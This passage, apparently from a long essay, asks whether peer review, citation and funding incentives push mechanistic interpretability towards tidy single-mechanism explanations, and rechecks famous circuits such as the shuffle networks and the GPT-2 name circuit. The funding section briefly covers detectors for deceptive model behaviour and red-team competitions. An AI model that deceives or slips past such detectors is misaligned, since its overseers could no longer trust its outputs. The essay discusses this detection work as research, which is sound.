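where $\alpha$ is the advantage when every reviewer is careful, and $\beta$ is how much it grows as careful review disappears. In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1, acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1 and exploratory research costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and hurried reviewers do the reverse. With only careful reviewers, exploratory research pays 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented research pays 0.35, so $\alpha$ is −0.1. With only hurried reviewers, the payoffs are 0.25 and 0.55. The advantage therefore rises by 0.4 in all, and acceptance-oriented research starts to pay better once a quarter of reviews are hurried.

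Acceptance-oriented research adds to reviewers' workload, and in the example reviewers do better by hurrying once more than half of authors produce it. The community can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with careful reviews and exploratory research, the other with hurried reviews and acceptance-oriented research. It accepts the same number of papers in both, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Small reforms may not move a community out of the second state. In the example, an institution can guarantee a recovery by arranging careful assessment for more than 75% of submissions.

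These figures follow from inputs that Liu and colleagues describe as illustrative. The loss of value occurs because they value an accepted acceptance-oriented paper at 0.6 and an accepted exploratory one at 1. When they raised the 0.6 to 1.2, behaviour did not change, but the supposedly worse state became the more valuable one. When they removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tried led to careful review.

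Liu and colleagues did not estimate any of these payoffs from real reviews, and they say that existing studies do not establish that $\beta$ is positive. They also cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel grant proposals. This complicates the complaint by Orgad and colleagues that publication rewards novelty, although people who distrust unfamiliar problems may still like new methods for familiar ones. The model has no variable for how tidy an explanation is. Applying it to circuits requires assuming the disputed preference, that hurried reviewers treat a single mechanism as a quick signal of merit.

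### What is known about interpretability papers

None of these studies specifically followed interpretability papers from submission to decision, so the evidence on how reviewers treat them is indirect. The closest figure is the 21.8% of workshop submissions that a reviewer flagged as insufficiently actionable, but that concerns how useful the work was, not how clean or positive its results were.

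Researchers also want citations, and these may reward clean explanations. According to Orgad and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) examined how other papers cite interpretability research and found that its influence was mainly conceptual. Most citations did not credit it with changing how anyone trained, designed or evaluated a model. A concept is easier to cite if it fits into a sentence, as single mechanisms usually do. But this citation pattern would also arise if interpretability had produced interesting ideas and few useful tools, whether or not the ideas were clean.

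The finding doesn't show whether later papers cite corrections as often as the original claims. To find out, someone could choose well-known circuits that later work has qualified, and count how many subsequent papers cite the original, the correction or both. If most cite only the original, a researcher who publishes an overly neat claim will lose little when someone corrects it.

Acceptance records could provide a rough test of whether reviewers and editors favour clean results. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) studied papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, including rejected ones. Researchers could take the interpretability papers from such records, have readers who don't know the decisions label each as reporting one mechanism or several, and compare the two groups' acceptance rates. NeurIPS would be harder to study because in 2021 it kept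 the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors released them.

Such a comparison could still mislead. Tran and colleagues found signs of strong institutional bias even after controlling for paper quality. If well-known laboratories write more single-mechanism papers, those papers will appear to do better because of who wrote them. The records also exclude messy studies that were never submitted.

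### An experiment on single mechanisms

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would invent a study of, say, how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and write several versions of the paper. Every version would have the same methods section, in which the team searches for a circuit, ablates whatever it finds and searches again for other mechanisms. Only the findings or their presentation would differ. Each reviewer would receive one version at random.

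| Version | What the paper reports | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | One circuit accounts for 90% of the behaviour, and further searches find nothing | Baseline |
| Several mechanisms | Three mechanisms together account for 90% | Against one mechanism: do reviewers prefer single mechanisms? |
| No mechanism | The searches find no circuit that matters | Against both versions above: do reviewers prefer positive results? |
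| Several mechanisms, simplified abstract | The same three mechanisms, but the title and abstract mention only the largest | Against several mechanisms: does hiding exceptions help? |

Both papers must include the second search, because if only the paper with three mechanisms did, reviewers could reasonably prefer that paper for its more thorough testing. Both must also explain the same share of the behaviour, because otherwise reviewers might be rewarding completeness. The researchers could plant identical errors in every version, as Emerson and colleagues did, to see whether a clean story makes reviewers less careful.

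Clarity is harder to control. Three mechanisms take more explaining than one, so an ordinary write-up of them would probably be harder to follow. If the researchers polish it until both papers are equally clear, they remove one of the most likely reasons for reviewers to prefer a single mechanism. They could include both a polished and an ordinary write-up of the three mechanisms to learn how much of any penalty comes from the writing.

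The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the preference. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two versions if each goes to

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

reviewers, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a one-point difference takes about 64 reviewers per version, and detecting half a point takes about 256. Four versions would then need about 1,000 reviewers, which only a large conference could easily supply. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several invented studies, since reviewers might respond to some peculiarity of the first one.

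Machine learning conferences have run randomised experiments before. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe one at ICML in 2026 that assigned reviewers stricter or looser rules on using language models. Which rules reviewers were given had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, showed some participants a flawed version of a paper and later corrected it, while others saw only the correct version. Fake submissions waste reviewers' time, so a conference would need to warn reviewers and let them opt out, as the orthopaedic journals did. Short descriptions like those in Chopra's survey would take less time to review, though people may judge a paragraph differently from a paper.

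The researchers should also show the descriptions to authors and ask how likely each paper is to be accepted. If authors wrongly expect reviewers to penalise untidy explanations, they may keep simplifying their findings.

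## Do single-mechanism explanations survive re-examination?

If reviewers prefer clean explanations, readers lose little as long as those explanations are correct. Researchers have rechecked several well-known explanations, and the three views of the field predict different results. Defenders of early science expect the explanations to hold up for the inputs originally studied, while critics of the methods expect rechecks to find rival explanations that pass the same tests. The clearest sign of bad incentives would be exceptions that the original researchers knew about, or could easily have found, and left out.

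A recheck can show that an explanation is wrong, meaning that the model doesn't work as described even on the inputs the researchers tested. It can also show that the explanation is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out something that contributes to the behaviour. Sometimes the paper is right, but readers overgeneralise it by applying it to inputs or models that the researchers never tested.

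### Two explanations of the same network

The most thoroughly argued dispute is about small networks that learn to combine shuffles. For five cards in a row, a shuffle is a rule for rearranging them, such as "reverse the order" or "swap the first two cards". There are 120 of these rules, counting the one that changes nothing. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. For example, reversing ABCDE gives EDCBA, and swapping the first two cards then gives DECBA, which one shuffle could have produced. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and combining its members group multiplication.

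The network receives the labels of two shuffles and has to output the label of the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. It never receives the cards, so it has to learn from examples how the 120 labels relate. It has one layer of neurons between its input and output. The task suits interpretability research because mathematicians understand the group completely and a computer can check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. During training, the network first memorises its examples and only much later starts to answer unseen pairs correctly, so it must have learned some of the group's structure.

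Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (February 2023) that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that can describe a movement in space, such as a rotation, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other. A representation of the group assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The simplest useful one is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices.

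Writing $\rho(a)$ for the matrix of shuffle $a$, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the two input shuffles into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

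This score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because undoing $c$ then puts every card back where it started. In the standard representation, the score is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. In the example above, the right answer, DECBA, scores 4. The candidate EDCBA puts three cards in the same place as DECBA, so it scores 2.

Chughtai and colleagues supported this with four kinds of evidence. In their main network, scores from the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the 120 logits, and deleting the rest did not affect performance. The weights that read in the shuffles used only 17 of 120 dimensions, exactly enough for the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the single number of the sign. They also reported that they could extract the product matrices from the neurons' activity, and that ablating the parts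 their algorithm relied on destroyed performance. Different networks learned different sets of representations, but the researchers claimed in their abstract that the algorithm can "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn on this task.

Ten months later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six, and argued that each neuron helps determine where a particular card ends up.

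Take a neuron that detects whether the card that starts in first place finishes in last place. The first shuffle moves this card to some place $k$. The second shuffle moves whatever card is in some place $m$ to last place. The card therefore finishes last exactly when $k = m$. The neuron adds one number that depends on $k$ to another that depends on $m$:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
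| Number if $k$ is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if $m$ is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel only when the places match. If $k$ and $m$ are both 2, the total is 0, but if $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 4, the total is 4. Neurons in these networks output positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, a rule called ReLU. Detecting negative totals therefore takes a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the card is not in last place. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and together they identify the shuffle. All the shuffles that put a given card in a given place form a set called a coset, which gives this account its name. Other neurons sort the shuffles into other kinds of cosets.

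The evidence for this account was also good. Over 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some kind than across all shuffles, and most responded almost identically within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Stander and colleagues also predicted that if pairs of neurons work together to detect a total other than zero, the network should improve when every neuron outputs the size of its total, ignoring its sign. This change did shrink the network's errors further, and they knew of no reason to expect that under the matrix account.

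They could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except for the sign. They thought the other evidence fitted both accounts, and the card example shows why. A network that counts how many cards $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place gives each candidate a score that differs only by a constant 1 from the score it would get by multiplying standard matrices. Agreement with the logits, which had seemed good evidence for matrices, therefore could not distinguish the two algorithms.

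ICML published both papers, a year apart, so its reviewers accepted two incompatible explanations of the same network. This fits the suggestion that conferences reward both bold claims and bold refutations. The teams showed little sign of rivalry. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions, and thanked Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### A third explanation, with a guarantee

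In October 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed an explanation for both teams' findings in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In the four-card case, which is the easiest to picture, each card is assigned to one corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners into one another's places. For five cards, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

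Each neuron takes one of these points, moves it according to the shuffle, and measures its new position along a fixed line. A matrix describes the movement, so the measurement follows the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The point also has only five possible destinations, so the measurement takes at most five values, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues proved that any measurement with both properties must have this structure.

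They also described how the neurons work together, which neither earlier paper had fully explained. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, with all the neurons measuring along the same line, so five points require 25 neurons. This explained why networks learn the group's second four-by-four representation much less often than the standard one, a puzzle the first paper had left unsolved. The second representation's smallest set of points has ten members, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons.

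To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a mathematical guarantee of accuracy, the approach that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favoured as a compact proof. (Jaburi worked on both papers.) A computer program first builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of shuffles $(x, y)$, the program finds a margin $m(x,y)$, which is how far the idealised network scores the right answer above its nearest rival. It then works out a limit $d(x,y)$ on how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the margin is larger than the limit, the real network must get that pair right. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore

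$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with } m(x,y) > d(x,y)}{14{,}400}$$

Suppose the idealised network puts the right answer 10 points ahead. If the real network could reduce this lead by at most 6, the right answer still wins by at least 4. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the program can't guarantee that the right answer wins, although it still may.

The guarantee is meant to test the explanation, since running the real network on all 14,400 pairs would already give its exact accuracy. If the explanation were false, the idealised network would differ greatly from the real one and the guaranteed accuracy would fall sharply. The explanation also has to reduce the computation needed, because otherwise the program could just try every pair. Producing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

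Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which solved the task. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them and zero for about half. The 55 networks that matched the explanation on inspection had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the 45 that did not match contributed essentially nothing. In some of these, the neurons measured along different lines. In others, the neurons for some pairs of points were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only about half of the networks.

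Wu and colleagues found that the coset account alone gave a guarantee of zero for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone either. They warned against treating these results as refutations, because translating an informal explanation into a proof can make the proof more pessimistic than necessary. Their criticism of the coset experiments was stronger. They repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing these experiments was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them could have counted against it.

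Lan and colleagues call both earlier papers partially correct, which seems fair, though they attribute the conflict to inconsistent methodology. All three teams used the same task and architecture, but the first two noticed different properties of the same neurons and took them for different algorithms. The matrix account was incomplete, and its middle step, the multiplication, has held up worst. Stander and colleagues could not find it, and Wu and colleagues say that the first paper left its workings as a black box. The coset account was also incomplete, because it did not mention one set of weights, the biases, and many different networks would have fitted its description. Both teams overclaimed, since Stander and colleagues also wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered their networks.

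This dispute is good evidence that the methods were at fault. Both teams could test every possible input on a tiny network whose task mathematicians understand perfectly, and their tests still didn't rule out either of two incompatible accounts. Incentives may have encouraged the word "completely", but they don't explain why the experiments failed to distinguish the accounts. The dispute is poor evidence that neat explanations usually hide several unrelated mechanisms, because the account that resolved it is fairly neat. Each network adds up several circuits that all work in a similar way.

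### A simple part that held up

All three teams agree on how the networks handle the sign. Combining shuffles works like adding even and odd numbers: two even shuffles or two odd ones make an even shuffle, and one of each makes an odd one. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if shuffle $x$ is even and −1 if it is odd. Wu and colleagues give the circuit's score for a candidate answer $z$, up to scale, as

$$s(z) - s(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[s(x)-s(y)] - s(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[s(y)-s(x)]$$

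If $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, both ReLU terms are zero and the score is $s(z)$, which favours even candidates. If their signs differ, one of the ReLU terms is 2, so the score is $s(z) - 2s(z) = -s(z)$, which favours odd candidates. Two neurons are enough to do this, and Stander and colleagues found at least two neurons devoted to the sign in every network they trained.

This single-mechanism explanation survived two re-examinations by people looking for faults, but it covers the easiest part of the problem. Knowing the sign rules out 60 of the 120 candidates, and the network needs its other circuits to choose among the remaining 60.

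The broader idea that networks learn representations has also lasted. It grew out of an explanation of networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. Researchers later distinguished two types of network for this task, "clock" and "pizza". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both types carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences.

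This algorithm resembles an old way of identifying a number by its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. The networks do something similar but approximate. On a clock with 59 hours, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer, and other groups narrow it further. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) returned to the question for every finite group and, as its title indicates, reached a result in favour of representations. In both lines of research, later work found a more general description that covered the rival explanations. Whether the first explanation survived depends on whether the reader cares about the general plan or the details.

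### The name circuit under other tests

Language models are harder to check because researchers don't know in advance which algorithm GPT-2 small uses to finish the sentence about Mary and John, and they can't test every sentence of that kind. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads do most of this task, but their paper also contains some of the best evidence that this circuit was incomplete.

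Their completeness test compares the average logit difference $F$ of the circuit $C$ and of the full model $M$ after both lose the same set of heads $K$:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

This gap should always be small, and it was when they removed heads at random or removed one whole type at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads that made the gap largest, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. They admitted that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". They also named further checks, on two types of head, that they had "omitted due to time constraints", and warned that a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium suggested more complicated behaviour.

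These admissions are mixed evidence on whether incentives are to blame. Time pressure leads researchers to stop early, but Wang and colleagues reported both the failures and the missing checks, and their paper still got into a leading conference and became famous.

A year later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a more precise form of activation patching can misidentify where a model stores a piece of information, such as the order of two names. Researchers use this method, which copies only one direction of a component's activity, to locate such information precisely.

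Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but nothing later in the model uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it stays at 0 on ordinary sentences. The component therefore outputs (1, 0) for a Mary-first sentence and (−1, 0) for a John-first one. A researcher copies the output's value along the diagonal direction, an equal mix of the two numbers, from the Mary-first sentence into the John-first one. The two outputs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

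The patch changes the answer by moving the second number from 0 to 1. This creates a pathway that the model doesn't use by itself, because only the first number carries the order of the names, and that number has no effect on the answer. The researcher sees the answer change and wrongly concludes that the model reads the order from the diagonal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their patches. They still credited the examples in that paper with advancing the field. The two sides disagree about what separates a real mechanism from one created by the experiment.

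The illusion has less bearing on the original circuit than later summaries may suggest. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a call for researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, cite it as a danger that the 2022 paper left open. But Wang and colleagues intervened on whole heads and the paths between them, not on single directions within a head. The illusion is a reason for care in claims about exactly what a head stores, but it doesn't show that any of the 26 heads was misidentified.

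Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit's best-known number 20 months after the original paper. (Chughtai had also led the first study of the shuffling networks.) They asked how far the 87% faithfulness score depended on the details of the experiment. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, and what to put in place of the missing activity. The seven earlier studies that they compared had used seven different combinations of such choices. When they varied these choices for the name circuit, the score moved in both directions:

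| Change to the experiment | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% when ablating only at the token positions the circuit leaves out |
| Substitute activity from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
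| Use only prompts in which the right name comes second | Higher than when it comes first |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. Miller and colleagues found the first result especially worrying because this version of the test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions.

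The last change in the table can make a large difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and these percentages average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared the averages, which gives the lower figure on their data too, so there is no sign that they chose this method to make the circuit look better.

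The example also shows how an average can hide failures on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, occasionally reaching tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes arise easily when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. Even without these extremes, the circuit matched the model poorly on many prompts, although it matched well on average.

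To find out whether one ablation method is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny models that other researchers had built from a known program instead of training them. One model calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Part of it receives a signal about each character's position, and this signal is the same for every input. The connection carrying the signal belongs to the circuit if the test is setting the signal to zero, which breaks the model, but not if the test is replacing it with the signal from another input, which changes nothing. An earlier study used the first test to define the correct circuit and the second to search for it, and concluded that three automatic search methods missed parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same test for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

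Two circuits for the same task can therefore differ without either being a mistake, because the right circuit depends on the question being asked. Researchers who want to know how GPT-2 small chooses between two names should keep the general information that a name comes next, which averaging does. If they also want to know how the model recognises that a name should come next, they have to remove that information, and they will find a different circuit.

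Even the behaviour is narrower than it sounds. In the 2022 paper, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same kind of task. Differences in the sentences or the scoring could account for this. The second test would be harder if it required the right name to beat every other word, not just the wrong name. In the 2022 paper, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

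The 2022 explanation was incomplete, as its discoverers said. None of these rechecks found that the name mover heads fail to copy names, and the claim that they do copy names has good direct support. When Wang and colleagues simulated these heads attending to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The claim that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance has held up badly if it is read as a fact about the circuit alone, because the figure depends heavily on how the experiment is run. The discoverers can't have known how heavily, but anyone who repeats the figure now should say how it was measured.

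### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

If a prompt mentions "Ms Okafor" and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Okafor". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. They had good causal evidence for very small models, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same point in training.

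Later that year, Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in the name circuit. Both passed the usual tests of finding an earlier pattern and copying what came next. In the circuit, however, their output carries information to other heads about where the repeated name first occurred. The description of what an induction head does therefore held up in a new setting, but it did not fully predict how the model would use the head.

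Three years after the original claim, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another type, function vector heads, in 12 language models. A function vector head carries a summary of the task that the prompt's examples illustrate, such as translating a word into French. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type, they found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training. This may help explain why the evidence from training had been misleading, because the appearance of induction heads could coincide with an ability that other heads later took over.

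In a second study from 2025, known as Hapax, researchers trained a model as usual except that it got no credit for predicting any token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but on 21 tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, it performed about as well overall as an ordinary model and did better on 13.

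This shows that a model can learn such tasks from its prompt without strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out that ordinary models use theirs, since a model that can't easily develop induction heads may develop another mechanism instead. The induction heads also didn't disappear entirely. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are better evidence about ordinary models, although, as usual with ablation, backup components may compensate for the ablated heads.

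Part of the conflict comes from the definition of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near its beginning. Copying repeated names and phrases helps a great deal with that, but much less with working out from three examples that the task is to translate into French. The original explanation still holds for copying but was incomplete for in-context learning as a whole. Readers who dropped the "might" and treated induction heads as *the* mechanism of in-context learning overgeneralised a claim that Olsson and colleagues had made more or less strongly depending on the evidence.

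### Finding the right partner

If a prompt says that Tom has the red bag and Lena has the blue one, a language model can say who has the blue bag. Research from about 2023 onwards, mostly on short lists of pairs, pointed to a positional mechanism for doing this, in which the model works out that the blue bag belongs to the second pair and retrieves the name from that pair.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested longer lists in nine models and on ten tasks. The researchers patched activity between prompts designed so that different mechanisms would lead to different answers. A model that used only position would always have given the name in the copied position after patching. The models often did this for pairs near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle of a long list, the positional signal became unreliable, and the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One uses the bag itself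 to find its owner, and the other uses a direct pointer to the owner's name. An account combining all three mechanisms matched the models' predictions about 95% of the time.

The earlier researchers were right about short lists. In a list of two or three pairs, almost every pair is near one end, so their prompts were unlikely to reveal the mechanism's weakness in the middle. They had started with an easy case, as defenders of early science recommend, and the explanation became more mixed when others tested harder ones. Anyone who assumed that the same mechanism would handle 20 pairs was overgeneralising. It took about two years for someone to publish a fuller account, although testing longer lists is not difficult. The first explanation may have lasted because it worked so well on the prompts everyone was using.

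Research on how language models refuse requests has followed a similar course. A 2024 paper reported a single direction for refusal, and later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), found several.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases are famous partly because someone corrected them, so they are weak evidence that clean explanations nearly always need correcting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of published circuits have a serious flaw and that researchers recheck 30 chosen at random. They will find about six flawed and 24 sound. If all six failures are published but only three of the confirmations are, readers will see six failures in nine rechecks and put the failure rate at 67%. The incentive to refute well-known claims, and the lack of credit for confirming them, would produce this kind of distortion.

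The bias could also run the other way, because an obscure circuit from a less careful team may have worse faults that nobody has looked for. Famous explanations tend to come from skilled teams who share their code and answer questions. A few of the same people also appear on both sides of these disputes. Nanda worked on the first account of the shuffling networks and on the warning about patching, and Chughtai helped to recheck the name circuit. Recent explanations have also had less time to attract critics, since the main corrections here took between ten months and three years.

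Even a random sample of four explanations would reveal little about the overall rate. If 47% of all clean explanations needed a major correction, all four in the sample would need one about 5% of the time, so that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly half to 100%. The count also depends on how a reader defines failure. Every explanation here needed additions, but the researchers who proposed it had usually described something real, and in two cases they had published warnings about its limits themselves.

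## Does funding steer which explanations are sought and reported?

Researchers can only recheck explanations that someone looked for and released, and both depend partly on who funds the work. A funder can make a neat result more likely without asking for one, by paying for interpretability instead of other safety research, favouring one method over its rivals, or posing a question that a single mechanism would answer most satisfyingly. It may also care what its researchers report. Funders' own documents show a lot about which topics and methods they favour, but very little about whether they influence results.

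### Who pays and what they ask for

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about 40 million dollars over five months for work in 21 areas. Seven concern model transparency, so only part of the money was for interpretability. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The list therefore steered applicants towards certain topics, but the call did not steer them towards neat explanations. Open Philanthropy also wrote that interpretability has had few practical uses and has rarely beaten black-box methods, which work only from a model's inputs and outputs.

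The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), set even stricter conditions for applicants. Anyone proposing to apply interpretability to a practical task had to compare it with the strongest black-box alternative. Open Philanthropy also welcomed research into why current techniques fail. For projects on finding features, it preferred ideas that differed substantially from existing techniques, to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It also suggested checking probes against a randomised model.

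A year later, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot programme on deception, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. It asked for tools that detect deceptive behaviour or steer a model away from it, and that "outperform baselines that do not rely on access to weights". It excluded work on the design of sparse autoencoders unless the work tested their effect on monitoring or steering. It also invited some negative results, such as evidence that ordinary further training consistently beats steering based on interpretability. Its separate, broader programme on trustworthy AI offers grants of up to $5 million.

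The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, comes closest to asking for a single mechanism. In the research agenda *Interpretability*, it poses as an open question whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that an advanced system would have to use to deceive anyone. A detector aimed at such a mechanism would catch every lie. AISI also asks whether several detectors could outperform a single one, and whether researchers have confused an intention to deceive with a model's representation of what is true.

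Funders who ask for working tools may not learn whether the explanation behind a tool is complete. Suppose a model lies through two mechanisms, A and B, and a detector catches 95% of the lies from A but only 10% of those from B. If A produces 90% of the lies in the test set, the detector catches 86.5% of the lies in that set. If the two mechanisms produce equal numbers of lies when people use the model, it catches only 52.5%. The researchers could have met their funder's performance target while describing the detector as finding *the* lying mechanism.

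Testing on unfamiliar cases would expose the gap. Schmidt Sciences asks for tools that generalise to realistic uses, and it defines deception broadly to cover false statements, misleading confidence, selective omission and tampering with evidence. Its *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition in which red teams face blue teams that must detect deceptive behaviours they do not know about in advance, so the blue teams cannot pick the prompts on which their explanations work best.

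Government and company funding overlap, so an academic with a government grant may be spending an AI company's money. AISI runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with backing from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and others. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined and that the total has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This money covers alignment research in general, and the 60 projects range from mathematics to economics.

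Venture investors have announced larger sums. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised 50 million dollars from investors including Anthropic. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire, announced the round on 22 April 2025. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable.

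Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, among the investors. The two rounds total five times the budget of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, although Goodfire also has products to build.

A start-up has to persuade investors that understanding models is possible and valuable. In 2025, Goodfire described its platform as giving direct, programmable access to a model's "internal thoughts", and listed SAEs among its team's achievements. Its 2026 announcement does not mention SAEs but points to uses, including halving a language model's hallucinations and identifying a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. These are the company's own claims, in promotional documents. They suggest that investors reward evidence of usefulness, which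 a messy explanation could also provide, but such announcements are unlikely to dwell on exceptions to an explanation.

### Why an AI company might pay for explanations

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the relevant safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of the 80 papers, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category, after methods for using human feedback. Elsewhere, the report attributes 12 of 17 mechanistic interpretability papers to Anthropic. The total of 17 may come from an earlier version, which the researchers corrected after finding that faulty code had excluded some papers. Anthropic's share of the 19 was between 63% and 74%, depending on who wrote the other two.

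With output this concentrated, one company's choice of method could shape what a large part of the field studies. Delaney and colleagues also considered why companies might or might not want to do such research:

| Incentive | Reason to fund interpretability | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Impressive work helps to attract technical staff | Most customers will hardly notice it |
| Regulation | A company that understands its models could comply more easily with rules on explainable decisions | Progress might bring burdensome rules sooner |
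| Usefulness | Better understanding could help engineers design better models | The benefits are indirect and hard to predict |

They add that the pattern may reflect Anthropic's particular values and history more than any general commercial incentive.

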